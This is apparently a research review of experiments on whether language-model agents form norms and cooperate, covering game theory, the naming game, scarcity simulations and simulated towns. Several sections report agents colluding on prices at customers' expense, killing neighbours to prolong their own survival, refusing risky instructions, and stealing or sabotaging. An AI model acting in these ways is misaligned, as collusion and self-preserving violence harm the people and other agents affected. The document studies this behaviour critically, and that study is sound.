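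The experiment was a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, team members argued in turn and then voted on whether their team would cooperate. Teams of ordinary Qwen3-14B agents cooperated 24.8% of the time. Replacing one member with a seed raised this to 62.2%, and a team of only seeds reached 95.6%. Training agents on general reasoning examples instead had almost no effect.

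The seed worked mainly by arguing. When it could announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation fell to 38%. Some of the effect remained after ordinary agents replaced the seeds. In teams that had three seeds, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, though the new teams could still see results from earlier rounds. Cooperation fell most when the game was described only as abstract payoffs or as an election, and hardly at all in stories about a pandemic or AI safety.

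The seed's own cooperation is not spontaneous, because the designers trained it to cooperate and to recruit others. Its teammates are a more mixed case. Nobody retrained them, rewarded them for cooperating or told them to agree, so their change of mind came from interaction, but Hsing and colleagues describe the spread as engineered. They also trained a seed to argue for defection, and one such agent lowered cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%. The experiment is therefore informative about how behaviour spreads once someone promotes it, but not about where cooperation would come from in a group without a seed. GPT-4o-mini's change of mind at the lake is closer to spontaneous, since nobody had trained DeepSeek-V3 specifically to persuade it.

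Seeds were less effective when agents met only in pairs. Hsing and colleagues put 100 agents in a version of Sugarscape with sugar and spice, where agents can break a deal after making it. Without seeds, neutral agents completed about 35% of their trades with each other, and three-quarters of the population starved. Making 20% or 40% of the population seeds didn't raise that overall rate. With 50% seeds, neutral agents completed 55% of their trades with each other late in the run, compared with 18% without seeds. The researchers think that agents whose first trades fail become distrustful, and that with fewer seeds this happens before they have met enough reliable partners.

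## Whether language models form norms or recall them

When GPT-4o agents in the fishing experiment agree to catch 10 tons each, they may have worked out from the size of the stock that this is the most they can safely take. They may also be recalling the usual advice about shared resources from their training text.

A recalled norm can still keep a lake stocked with fish, so the difference may not matter to someone who only wants cooperative agents. But agents that recall a solution depend on someone having written it down, and they may do badly where the familiar solution is wrong. People also inherit most of their norms. Barrie and Törnberg point out that a similar problem arises with humans, since economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games.

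### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested language models on the naming game, a standard model of how a group settles on a word. In the main version, a program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five games. The prompt describes a two-player game with no mention of a larger group, so the agents aren't told to reach a general agreement.

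The whole group still came to use a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with Llama 2 (a round contains more games in a larger group). Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on one letter, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each about half the time, yet groups mostly settled on M. The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other, to see how many it took to convert the rest.

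| Model | Runs that settled on M (of 40) | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Experiments with people suggest that a committed quarter of a group is enough to change its norm. Across the models, the share needed ranged from one agent in 48 to two-thirds of the group, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that the share needed also varies with group size but is constant in large groups.

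The preference for M appeared as agents gained experience. By its third game, a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 93.6% of the time, while one that had matched on M and then met Q switched to Q only 84.1% of the time and stayed with M the other 15.9%. When two such agents play each other, the average number playing M therefore rises from 1 to 0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095. That gain of about a tenth of a player per meeting is enough to tip the whole group after many games.

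### The dispute over data leakage

One of Barrie and Törnberg's two objections was that the program narrows an agent's vocabulary to the last word that matched, which makes later matches more likely and agreement trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* answers that this rule is a normal part of the naming game, and that agreement within one pair doesn't explain agreement across a group whose pairs have settled on different words. The objection also seems overstated for these agents, because their prompt offers every letter in every game and, in the figures for Llama 3.1, agents usually gave up a successful letter after a single mismatch.

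The more serious objection was that the models' training data already included descriptions of such games and their results, a problem known as data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would settle on one option.

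According to the reply, the models were describing a different game. When the researchers asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, they always answered one player. The advice to stick with the first successful word works for a pair, but in a larger group it would leave different pairs stuck on different words.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that every agent keeps a letter that has just matched and otherwise copies its partner, as the Llama 3.1 agents almost always did after their first game. An agent playing Q and one playing M then swap letters, while two agents that match keep theirs. The number of agents on each letter never changes, so the group never agrees. Agreement has to come from how agents respond to longer, mixed histories, and no textbook gives a rule for how often to switch after one match and one mismatch.

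The original researchers therefore have the better argument about the details, because published work on the naming game doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 groups drop Q or why Claude groups favour M less strongly. Their argument from committed minorities is weaker. They say agents following a remembered script would have kept the established letter, but published studies also describe such reversals, and agents that copy recent partners would switch anyway.

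Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement by itself is weak evidence of discovery. Flint Ashery and colleagues reworded the prompt and replaced the letters with random strings, but neither change hides the structure of the game. The reply also discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. It concedes that in informal tests in early 2024, most models' responses cited published research as the basis for their choices in this game. Models may also draw on published research in social dilemmas.

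Later work by the same team suggests that the choice of word is not always open. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate very large groups. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest.

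Groups did not always settle on the word a single agent preferred. Llama agents initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Interaction therefore affects the result, and testing one agent wouldn't reveal it. But if every large group of a given model ends up with the same word, the model's training has in effect determined that word, even if not through text about naming games.

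### Asking agents what they expect

Even a convention that arises through interaction isn't a norm unless the agents also have expectations about what is typical and what is acceptable. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) asked agents for these expectations directly. Twelve agents in groups of four played a public goods game for 20 rounds, contributing up to 10 tokens each. After every round, each agent privately reported what contribution it considered typical and what it considered acceptable.

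Agents' answers grew more alike over time, but the agents agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. Agents that had contributed less than they considered acceptable tended to contribute more in the next round. This link was too weak to detect among GPT-4o-mini agents, which often reported no clear standard.

These results suggest a norm more strongly than matching contributions alone would. But asking the questions also changed the agents' behaviour, because the program included earlier answers in later prompts. This raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens, depending on the model. A model trained on text about fairness can also recall the expected answer when asked what is acceptable. Measuring expectations therefore helps distinguish a norm from imitation, but it doesn't show whether the group formed the norm or the model already had it.

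### Cooperation without hints

Researchers can more easily remove the hints they put in the prompt themselves. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran three competitive scenarios, mainly with GPT-4, and left out suggestions such as "you may cooperate" and revealing phrases such as "price war". They don't count cooperation as spontaneous if it comes from the model's prior knowledge or from its training to be helpful.

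In one scenario, 24 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won $1. Their choices varied widely without discussion and became much more alike after up to three rounds of it. Agents explicitly told to cooperate all chose the same number after one round, so the ordinary prompt did not have the same effect as telling them to cooperate.

This game rewards agreement because tied winners each receive the full $1. If all 24 agents choose the same number, they all win. An agent that instead picks a slightly lower number may become the only winner, but it still gets $1. Since no agent gains by breaking the agreement, this is not a social dilemma.

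The pricing scenario is a better test. Two firms set prices over hundreds of rounds, and each can win customers by undercutting the other. With ordinary competition the price would be about 6, while two firms acting as one would charge 8. In the run the researchers chart, firms that couldn't communicate settled near 7 after about 400 rounds. Firms that could talk began making price agreements within the first 30 rounds and ended up close to 8. When the researchers cut off communication after 400 rounds, prices settled between 7 and 8, with the firms still cooperating at their customers' expense.

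The third scenario had 100 agents leaving a room by three exits. Those that could talk spread out more evenly among the exits but escaped only slightly faster. On average, 92.2 agents had escaped by round 30 with communication and 88.4 without.

One would expect prices to rise slowly whether the firms learned by experience that collusion pays or started with that knowledge. Wu and colleagues argue that the slow rise counts against recall, since a model that recalled the answer would have set the best price immediately. But each firm learned about demand from its own past results, so even a model with full knowledge of cartels would have had to try different prices to find the most profitable one.

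The number game has a similar problem. Without discussion, GPT-4's choices resembled those of 61,140 people who played the game for *The New York Times*, with the same peak at 33. The researchers take this as a sign of humanlike reasoning, but the newspaper published its results in 2015, so they could have been in GPT-4's training data. Removing hints shows that the agents can cooperate without being told to, but they may still have recognised the situation.

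### Fifty norms to learn from scratch

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, invented norms that a model is unlikely to have read about. A newcomer enters a small simulated community, such as a café or a clothing shop, where the other agents already follow a hidden norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, like the harmless-berry taboo in Köster and colleagues' experiment. They govern where agents may go and how they move, queue and share seats or doors. For example, one norm might require a zigzag queue, and another might reserve certain doors for agents with a particular shirt colour.

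An agent can always physically break a norm, but a red X then appears on it for one step, visible to everyone. The newcomer has its own tasks, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. For 200 steps it acts, watches the others and keeps a written guess about the norm. The researchers then freeze the guess and test the newcomer in new situations where the most direct route always breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it finishes its tasks without ever breaking the norm.

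| Newcomer | Success in the same layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure takes the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the tasks, not how well a typical person would do. The comparison between the two GPT-5.6 Sol results is more informative because it shows that the model could usually follow a norm once it knew it. Most of its failures therefore came from failing to work out what the norm was.

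The stronger models improved their guesses quickly in the first 50 steps, then made little further progress even though they kept breaking the norm. They learned most from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this imagined rule 173 times without punishment but kept that guess until it was punished itself.

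Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permissible actions and judge other agents' moves, which raised its success on new norms from 0% to 13.7%. The model's guesses still hardly changed after it observed other agents.

This pattern may explain why the same kind of agent can do well in the naming game, where every game gives an agent direct feedback on its own choice, the evidence these models use best. A newcomer to a community often has to learn by watching which actions get others punished. Models that are poor at this would have to rely more on norms they already know. Their difficulties in NormGym therefore make recall a more plausible explanation when a simulated society quickly adopts a familiar norm.

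However, NormGym doesn't test whether a group can create a norm. The other agents follow fixed programs, the norm never changes, and the software punishes every violation immediately. A model could be bad at learning an existing community's norms and still help form new ones.

### Disguising the game and changing the payoffs

A group version of NormGym would need a new problem as well as a new norm. Barrie and Törnberg say they would be more convinced by a completely novel game, but such a game would also have to represent some human behaviour worth studying. A simpler option is to disguise a familiar game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) disguises the Prisoner's Dilemma in steps. It first removes a hint about the solution, then describes the game neutrally, rescales the payoffs and finally renames "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle"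 and "Square". Removing the hint made no difference, but one model's tendency to defect depended on recognising the named game, not on working through its payoffs. Recall can therefore produce selfish behaviour as well as cooperation.

Hiding the theory being tested also changed the outcome of a friendship experiment that *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated. The theory, from psychology, predicts that groups of three will become "balanced", for example by having two friends share an enemy. When the prompt revealed the theory and listed everyone's relationships, 60.7% of groups ended up balanced. When the prompt hid the theory and agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, 34.4% did. Concealing the theory accounted for most of the drop, and making agents talk had almost no effect on its own.

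If agents act differently when a familiar game is reworded but its payoffs stay equivalent, the wording must have mattered. Unchanged behaviour is less informative, because the agents may have reasoned from the payoffs or recognised the game despite the new wording. Likewise, if removing political labels from a simulated society doesn't change behaviour, the agents may still have recognised what the labels described.

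A test can avoid much of this ambiguity by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) sets out such a test, comparing each original game with a version that has a new story, one that also has different numbers, and one that rewards the opposite behaviour. In the last version of the naming game, agents gain by choosing different names. If they still converge on one name, they are repeating the familiar answer instead of following the rules they were given.

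The altered ultimatum game gives the responder 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder that follows the payoffs should therefore turn down 37 points, although that is a fairly ordinary offer in the original game. Researchers test each model with a fixed range of offers, from 10 to 50 points, to see where it starts accepting. They also ask separately whether the model recognises the game, so they can compare recognition with behaviour.

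Researchers could alter a fishery in the same way, so that the stock recovers only if agents thin it out heavily. Agents that learned from their catches would start taking more, while agents repeating the usual lesson about overfishing would keep urging restraint. Agents may already have repeated that lesson in Rehm's experiment, where most Mistral Large 3 agents starved because they caught too little, even though the lake was healthy. Poor arithmetic could also explain that result, so a deliberate test would be better.

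Another approach is to control what the model is trained on. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. Text from before 1950 wouldn't describe Axelrod's tournaments, Ostrom's studies of villages or the naming game, but it could include Hobbes and Hume. A model trained on it would therefore be more useful for testing whether agents can work out how to share a fishery than whether they would come up with the idea of a sovereign.

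## Whether harsher scarcity brings cooperation or conflict

In the naming game and most versions of the fishery, an agent that does badly loses points or profit. In a survival world it can starve, and researchers have made opposite predictions about how that threat affects cooperation. Hungry agents may pool what they have because none can survive alone, or they may take a neighbour's food because there is little else to eat.

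### What theory predicts

Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page (2021) argue in *Dying to cooperate* that harsher scarcity can favor cooperation. In their simulation, a hunter can catch a hare alone and gain 1 unit of energy, while catching a stag takes two hunters and gives each 2 units. Every hunter burns energy at a set rate and pursues the same prey all its life. When hunters burn energy slowly, hare hunters do better, because stag hunters waste time following partners who won't help. When they burn it fast, hares no longer provide enough to live on, and only stag hunters survive.

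The researchers also had 132 people play a version of this game. The less energy players had left, the more likely they were to switch from hares to stags. But according to the instructions, a hare was worth a guaranteed 100 calories and a stag a 50% chance of 200, which is the same on average, so players low on energy may have been gambling more than cooperating.

This game is a Stag Hunt, so an agent gains nothing by abandoning a cooperating partner. Scarcity may have the opposite effect where agents can gain by attacking. In the game Gathering, for example, reinforcement learners fired at each other more when apples were scarce.

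Both predictions may be right at different levels of hardship. Pereda, Zurro and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence and Evolution of Cooperation Under Resource Pressure*, simulated 300 foragers. In each period, a forager finds either 1 unit of food or nothing, and it can give part of what it finds to a forager that found nothing. Any forager that ends up with too little goes hungry. Foragers copy others who go hungry less often than they do.

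Suppose half the foragers find one unit of food each, and every forager needs 0.4 units. A lucky forager can keep 0.4 and give away 0.6, which is enough to feed an unlucky one. If every forager needs 0.8, a lucky one can spare only 0.2, so it would take four of them to feed one unlucky forager.

Pereda and colleagues tried 49 combinations of how likely foragers were to find food and how much they needed, with 30 runs of each. Under moderate hardship, foragers came to keep what they needed and give away the rest, preferably to others who had been generous. When food was easy to get, almost any strategy worked, so the amount they gave drifted at random. When food was very hard to get, conditions favoured giving little, but no strategy lasted.

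Two studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma also found that scarcity can increase cooperation. *Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata revisited* reports the most cooperation when agents need an intermediate score to survive, provided the temptation to defect is moderate. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (2013) describes populations that contain only defectors when resources are abundant but include some cooperators when resources are scarcer.

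In all these simulations, hardship affects cooperation by changing which strategies survive or spread. Language-model agents in a single run mostly don't go through that process. They read that their food is low and respond, so the theory may not apply to them even if it is right about evolution.

### Killing and sharing in a language-model Sugarscape

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a world like Sugarscape on a 30-by-30 grid for eight language models from 2024 and 2025. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and having a child uses 150. A food source provides 50. Agents can give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take it. The prompt contains no instruction to try to survive, but it includes a warning that agents die if their energy runs out and a statement that they can kill others "to get their energy".

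When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, though the prompt listed reproduction as an option. The researchers then let agents running on several models share, attack and reproduce for 1,000 steps, in populations of up to 60. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini-2.5-Flash agents shared less when they attacked more, and GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced often but shared little.

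Masumori and Ikegami tested extreme scarcity by putting two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. They ran the test with the ordinary prompt and again with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the share of trials with an attack or a gift.

| Model | Attack, ordinary prompt | Gift, ordinary prompt | Attack, "game" prompt | Gift, "game" prompt |
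|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and one of six with the "game" prompt, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the larger models tested, and neither attacked in any of these trials, which doesn't fit Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

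Cooperation couldn't prevent either agent's death in this test. The two agents have 40 units of energy between them, and each burns at least 1 per step. If both stay still, they live for about 20 steps. If one kills the other immediately, it lives for about 40. Giving energy away only moves it from one agent to the other. The test therefore shows which models will kill to delay their own death, but not whether scarcity makes agents cooperate.

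The size of the reward can't explain why agents seldom killed when food was plentiful. In a published example from the larger world, an agent has 343 units, so killing it would yield about as much as seven food sources. A purely greedy agent would have had more reason to attack there than in the famine. The models seem to have responded to being close to death, or to what people usually do in stories about it.

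The two settings also differed in much more than food. One had up to 60 agents who could reproduce, while the other had two who could not. The researchers tested no levels of scarcity in between.

Another experiment tested whether agents would follow an instruction that put their survival at risk. Agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north, and in one version they had to cross a strip of poison that the prompt said would soon kill them. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. When the route crossed the poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in a third of trials, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 83%, and the other three in all of them.

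A single survival instinct that is stronger in some models than in others doesn't explain these results. Gemini-2.5-Pro killed its neighbour in half the famine trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its energy away but mostly refused to cross the poison. Refusing may also have been sensible, because an agent that expects to die before reaching the treasure has no reason to set out. Even the models that always complied got only about half as far north as on the safe route, presumably because they died on the way.

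### The Survival Arena and its inverted U

Pasichnyk (2026) varied scarcity in smaller steps and reports that cooperation among language-model agents followed an inverted U, highest at medium scarcity. The paper's title, *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, refers to a psychological law that people and animals perform best under medium stress.

Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet live on a 9-by-9 grid. Food regrows at eight places, called nodes, and tokens regrow at five others. Each turn, an agent loses a fixed amount of food, called upkeep, and takes one action. It can gather, move, rest, train, propose a trade, or use a token to attack another agent on the same square. An agent without food dies. Agents get no advice on how to behave, but they read in their prompt that they are in a "survival arena", which may itself suggest fighting.

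Pasichnyk kept the nodes the same and changed only the upkeep. The last two columns of the table show the reported trades and attacks divided by the total number of actions.

| Upkeep | Completed trades | Attacks | Turns | All actions | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 76 | 60 | 648 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 537 | 2.2 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 419 | 6.9 | 14.6 |
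| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 308 | 5.2 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 201 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

The claim rests on the number of completed trades, which peaked at an upkeep of 5. But at an upkeep of 7 the game lasted only 20 turns, so agents had less time to trade. When upkeep rose from 5 to 7, completed trades fell by 72%, but trades per action fell by only 42%. Agents at the harshest level still completed more than twice as many trades per action as those at the mildest. They also tried to trade more often than agents at any other level, in 9.5% of their actions, but fewer than half of those attempts succeeded.

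So early deaths explain much of the fall, though perhaps not all of it. The number of actions shrinks as agents die, which is a good reason to divide the count by the number of actions, although Pasichnyk prefers the raw count for the same reason. Comparing the first 20 turns of every run would be fairer still, since agents have more potential partners early on.

Counting only trades also leaves out the fighting. Attacks outnumbered trades in every one of these runs, and attacks per action also peaked at an upkeep of 5. At that level, agents seem to have both traded and fought more, rather than become more cooperative.

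Food was short even at the mildest level in the table, an upkeep of 2. The eight food nodes each regrew 3 units per turn, or 24 in total, while the sixteen agents needed 32. Only three agents survived that run. At an upkeep of 7, the nodes could sustain only three agents over the long term.

The biggest weakness is that each upkeep level was run only once, except for an upkeep of 2, which was run twice and produced 11 and 12 trades. Pasichnyk takes the similar totals as a sign that results vary little. But three earlier runs with the same upkeep and number of nodes, on an older version of the program, produced 37, 4 and 0 trades. That range is wider than the range of the whole curve, and 37 is above the curve's supposed peak. The older version was also run once with an upkeep of 0, where agents completed 0 trades and attacked 6 times, and once with an upkeep of 1, where they completed 3 trades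 and attacked 16 times. This is slight evidence that agents with enough food interact little.

Pasichnyk also ran one game in which agents could reproduce if they persuaded a partner to accept them. With an upkeep of 2, no agent attacked another in 40 turns. Perhaps agents stopped fighting because they needed living partners, but the grid and the available actions had also changed, and one run isn't enough to identify the cause.

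### When thinking uses up energy

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small language models start with a reserve of energy and lose some whenever they generate tokens, the pieces of words that make up their output. A model that runs out of energy shuts down, but a donation can revive it.

Each use of a model costs

C = k × T × S^α

where *T* is the number of tokens, including those spent on reasoning, and *S* is the model's size, from 4 to 9. The researchers set *k* to 0.015 and α to 0.5. If a model of size 4 writes 4,000 tokens, it pays 0.015 × 4,000 × √4 = 120 units. A model of size 9 pays 180 for the same amount of text.

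Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, called jobs. An easy job gives 200 units, a medium one 500 and a hard one 800. Agents who solve the same job split the reward, so if both agents in the example solve the same easy job, each gets 100 units and loses energy overall.

Each run lasts 30 days, with 12 jobs a day. Every day, the agents first recommend actions to one another, and then each attempts a job, donates or does nothing. The goal in the prompt is to maximise the agent's own energy in one condition and the group's total energy in the other. The table gives averages over five runs.

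| Model | Size | Days active, own energy | Days active, group energy | Donations as a share of actions, group energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent with the selfish goal donated. With the group goal, donors sent nearly everything to the two largest models and sometimes shut down as a result. The donations barely helped the group stay alive. The five agents were active for a combined total of 112 out of a possible 150 days with the group goal, compared with 109 with the selfish goal.

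Reviving Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, also usually wasted the group's energy, because it earned only about 36 units from jobs for every 100 it used. The agents followed the spirit of their instruction, but a more calculating group would have left it off.

When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for size, every agent stayed active and none donated under either goal. The group-minded agents therefore gave only to rescue others. This fits the idea that need brings out generosity, at least among agents already prompted to care about the group.

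When discussion was removed, agents chose the same job as each other more often but stayed active longer. Duplicate choices rose from 13 to about 21 per run under the selfish goal and from 9 to about 21 under the group goal, partly because more agents were active. Talking uses energy, and without it the agents were active for a total of 133 days under the selfish goal and 143 under the group goal. In the fishery, talking helped agents avoid overuse and carried no penalty. Here it improved coordination but seems to have used more energy than it saved.

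When agents had no memory, hard jobs rose from 38% to 57% of their attempts with the selfish goal and from 36% to 58% with the group goal. The agents could no longer see how often attempts at hard jobs had failed, and their survival varied more from run to run.

The researchers then cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a day. Total active days hardly changed, at 106 with the selfish goal and 108 with the group goal. Selfish agents still never donated, and group-minded agents donated about as often as before. But this wasn't a severe test of scarcity, because six jobs were still enough for each of the five agents to have one. The cut mostly reduced their choice of jobs.

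In another variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B agents with the selfish goal did this, four times in total. Sabotage uses up the agent's action for the day and earns it nothing, so its rarity is weak evidence about whether the agents would rob one another if they could. However, selfish agents recommended the same job to several rivals more often than group-minded agents did, which harmed others without using up a turn.

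### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in what helping can achieve. Scarcity can encourage sharing only while agents still have something useful to share. Pereda and colleagues' foragers had a surplus that was worth more to a hungry neighbour than to its owner, but Masumori and Ikegami's two starving agents had no surplus. Gifts could do more in the Energy Society than in a world where death is final, because a donor could revive an agent that had shut down.

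The rewards for attacking also differed across these environments. In the language-model Sugarscape, a killer got all of its victim's energy. Killing a rival in the Survival Arena left more food for the remaining agents, as did removing one in Gathering. Sabotage in the Energy Society gained an agent nothing, and agents almost never chose it.

But payoffs alone don't predict what language models do, since five of the eight models in the famine test never attacked. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) found similar variety among 11 models that could take a forbidden resource that humans needed. Scarcity made many of them behave less ethically, while others always behaved well or always behaved badly.

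In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents live in a world where they can give or take energy, reproduce and leave written notes. They were more aggressive when food was abundant than in most of the scarce conditions. Food may not be the reason, because the agents with abundant food also had a longer memory than most of the others, and each condition had only five runs.

Time matters because cooperation often brings benefits later than theft does. At an upkeep of 5 in the Survival Arena, an agent could live for about 12 turns on its starting food, compared with about 30 at an upkeep of 2. Agents close to death may have no time to find a partner, let alone build trust.

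Moderate scarcity may not generally help agents cooperate, since groups in Rehm's fishery showed no sign of managing better together under it. The study ran each level of scarcity 40 times with laws and 40 times without. At the middle level, the lake could supply just enough fish for the whole run if agents saved some early on. Only 5% of groups got through without anyone starving, whether or not they could pass laws, which is far fewer than with a healthy lake. However, survival is a different measure from willingness to cooperate.

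Finally, the instructions differ, and small changes in how they are written can have a large effect. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma the same description of themselves in different layouts, such as plain prose or a table. With 30 runs per layout, changing the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point.

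Scarcity may even make instructions matter more. When Rehm's lake could no longer feed everyone, appeals to duty or self-interest changed the share of agents who accepted their own expulsion by nearly 90 percentage points. When fish were plentiful, the same appeals changed it by no more than 9 points.

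## Simulated towns with votes and constitutions

Most agents in the scarcity experiments could share food or fight over it, but they had no lasting laws. Two larger projects gave language-model agents a written constitution and let them vote on changes to it.

### A tax in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024) describes villages of language-model agents that the company Altera built in the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities shared a village for 20 minutes. They soon took up different trades, including farming, mining, guarding and blacksmithing, and mostly stuck to them. When Altera removed the part of the program that let agents track one another's intentions, they no longer settled into lasting trades.

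Altera didn't assign the trades, but it gave every agent the same goal of surviving together and building an efficient village. Some agents became scouts and strategists when Altera changed the goal to a military society, and curators and collectors when the goal was artistic. Agents that share a goal don't face a social dilemma, so this experiment shows a team dividing up its work.

A second experiment tested whether agents obey laws. A constitution required 25 villagers to put about 20% of their belongings into a community chest whenever a signal announced tax season. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes. Halfway through, an election manager turned the villagers' comments into amendments, held a vote and updated the constitution.

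Before the vote, villagers paid about 20% in tax even when all three campaigners opposed taxes. In one run, payments fell to 9% after an amendment lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%. Payments stayed the same when Altera kept the constitution fixed regardless of what the villagers wanted, so the campaigners changed what villagers paid by changing the law.

This is good evidence that agents will follow a written rule and can use a procedure to amend it. But Altera supplied the tax, the voting procedure and the election manager. It also acknowledges that agents built on models trained on human knowledge can't show democracy emerging from scratch, and that its agents lack strong drives such as survival.

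### Five towns with the same laws

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, gave agents a constitution and also made them work to stay alive. The researchers, at the start-up Emergence AI, ran five copies of a town for 15 days. Each copy had ten agents, more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools (actions such as sending a message or paying someone). The towns had the same roles, laws and starting conditions but ran on different models. One used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, one Gemini 3 Flash, one Grok 4.1 Fast and one GPT-5-mini, while the fifth used a mix of all four.

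Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging uses credits, and each agent starts with three. Every few days, agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves more credits. They can also give credits away or steal them. A single theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to 10, so it can leave the victim unable to recharge.

Agents could also punch one another, make threats and set buildings on fire. They couldn't kill each other in a fight, because an agent died only if it ran out of energy or was removed by a vote. The town therefore lacked the danger central to Hobbes's argument, that anyone might kill anyone else.

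Any agent at the town hall could propose a law, a new tool or the removal of a resident. A proposal needed the support of 70% of the agents, including the proposer, so in a full town the proposer needed six more votes. A hidden administrator, also a language model, then carried out the decision.

The crime totals in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own post about the experiment, and the other figures come from the paper.

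| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, around 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | No votes | 0 |

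Towns with less crime did not always have more survivors. All the Gemini agents survived, although they committed 683 crimes. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two, the second-lowest total of any town, but they all died because they didn't do what they needed to do to stay alive.

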